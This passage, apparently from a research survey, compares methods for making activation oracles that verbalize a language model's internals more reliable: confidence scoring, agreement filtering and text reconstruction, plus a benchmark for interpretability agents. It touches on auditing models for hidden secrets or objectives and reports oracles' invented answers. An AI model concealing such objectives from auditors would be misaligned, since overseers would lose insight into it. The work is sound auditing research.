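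Scoring each of the 20 possible words was by far the best method and also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Almost every wrong free-text answer named none of these words, and the oracle often wrote "secret" or "password" instead. Where free text failed this way, scoring the candidates still found the right word a third to a half of the time. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates. For that situation, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers and measuring how often they agree.

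All five methods only assign a confidence to each answer, so using them as filters requires choosing a threshold and discarding the answers below it. With a list of candidates, at least 90% of the answers in the most confident half were correct for every oracle.

### Filtering by agreement

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filter answers by agreement. They draw ten answers for each item and keep the item only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were correct. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of these were correct.

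If both figures describe the same set of items, they also give the filter's pass rates. Out of 100 items:

| | Before filtering | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46.6 | 18.3 | 39% |
| Wrong answers | 53.4 | 1.1 | 2% |

This filter is much stricter than the one in the invented FAX example, which let through 25% of false claims, but it also rejects about three fifths of the correct answers. That may suit an auditor who needs a few reliable leads, but not a user who wants an answer to a particular question.

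Agreement between the oracle's samples also differs from FAX's tests because it shows whether the oracle is consistent, not whether its claim is true of the target model. A verbalizer that always gave the same fact from its own knowledge, like the one that had learned about fictional people, could pass every time. The filter works on the secret-word task because the wrong answers there usually vary. It might be less effective when the oracle's prior strongly favours one wrong answer.

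Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracle's training, mainly with questions that are hard to answer from the surrounding text alone. The oracle then gave more specific answers and followed instructions better, but the researchers still report frequent hallucinations.

### Reconstructing the text first

Another approach is to prevent invented details from entering the answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) splits the process into two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, which a user can read to check whether it supports the answer.

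Zhao and colleagues first trained the reconstructing model to reproduce the source text. They then generated several reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer those that kept more of the general meaning, details, names and numbers. On new texts from the sources used in training, this raised the average score for Llama 3.1 8B's activations to 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier verbalizer.

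A harder test used 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, unlike anything in the training data. The table compares three other verbalizers with the method before and after preference training. Its last column shows the scores of a model that received no information about the patient.

| Share of summaries | Three other verbalizers | Reconstruction only | After preference training | No information |
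|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Invented name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Age within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Key medical finding | 1–4% | 11% | 12% | 0% |

The other verbalizers almost always invented a name, whereas the new method usually left the name out, which is a much safer mistake. This improvement appeared before preference training, so it probably comes from reconstructing the text without a question that requires a name. Preference training slightly increased the number of invented names, reduced accuracy on sex to that of a model without any information, and made the text more repetitive.

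This method makes fabrication less likely and easier to notice, but it doesn't filter claims or attach a confidence level to them. Zhao and colleagues compare the output with the source text, so "faithful" in their title has a narrower meaning than it does for explanations of decisions. Reconstructing the input is the goal of their method, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as a shortcut. A perfect reconstruction would show that the activation contains the patient's age, but not that the model used it.

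### Do internals help an agent explain a model?

Barez and colleagues recommend treating descriptions of a model's internals as hypotheses and testing them with interventions. They give the example of a model that may have a hidden gender bias. An agent could use a probe to check whether the activations contain information about gender, then push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the answers change. This kind of test is closest to what FAX does because it compares a specific claim with the target model's behaviour, which the confidence estimates, the agreement filter and the reconstruction method don't do.

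For now, access to internals doesn't seem to help agents much. Citing later work by Karvonen and others, Barez and colleagues report that tools such as activation oracles provide no clear benefit to interpretability agents. An agent that only chooses prompts and studies the answers can also produce useful explanations. The oracles' errors could explain the lack of a clear benefit, but so could tasks in which the model's answers already contain what the agent needs to know.

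*Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark that could help separate these possibilities. The researchers train an LLM to follow a hidden decision tree that uses some of ten named input fields, much like a small credit classifier. Every agent sees the same ten inputs and decisions, and some agents also receive an interpretability tool's output for those inputs. All the agents then predict the model's decisions on new inputs, so any difference in accuracy measures what the tool adds. Because the researchers know the tree, they can also check whether the tool's output identified the fields that determine the decision.
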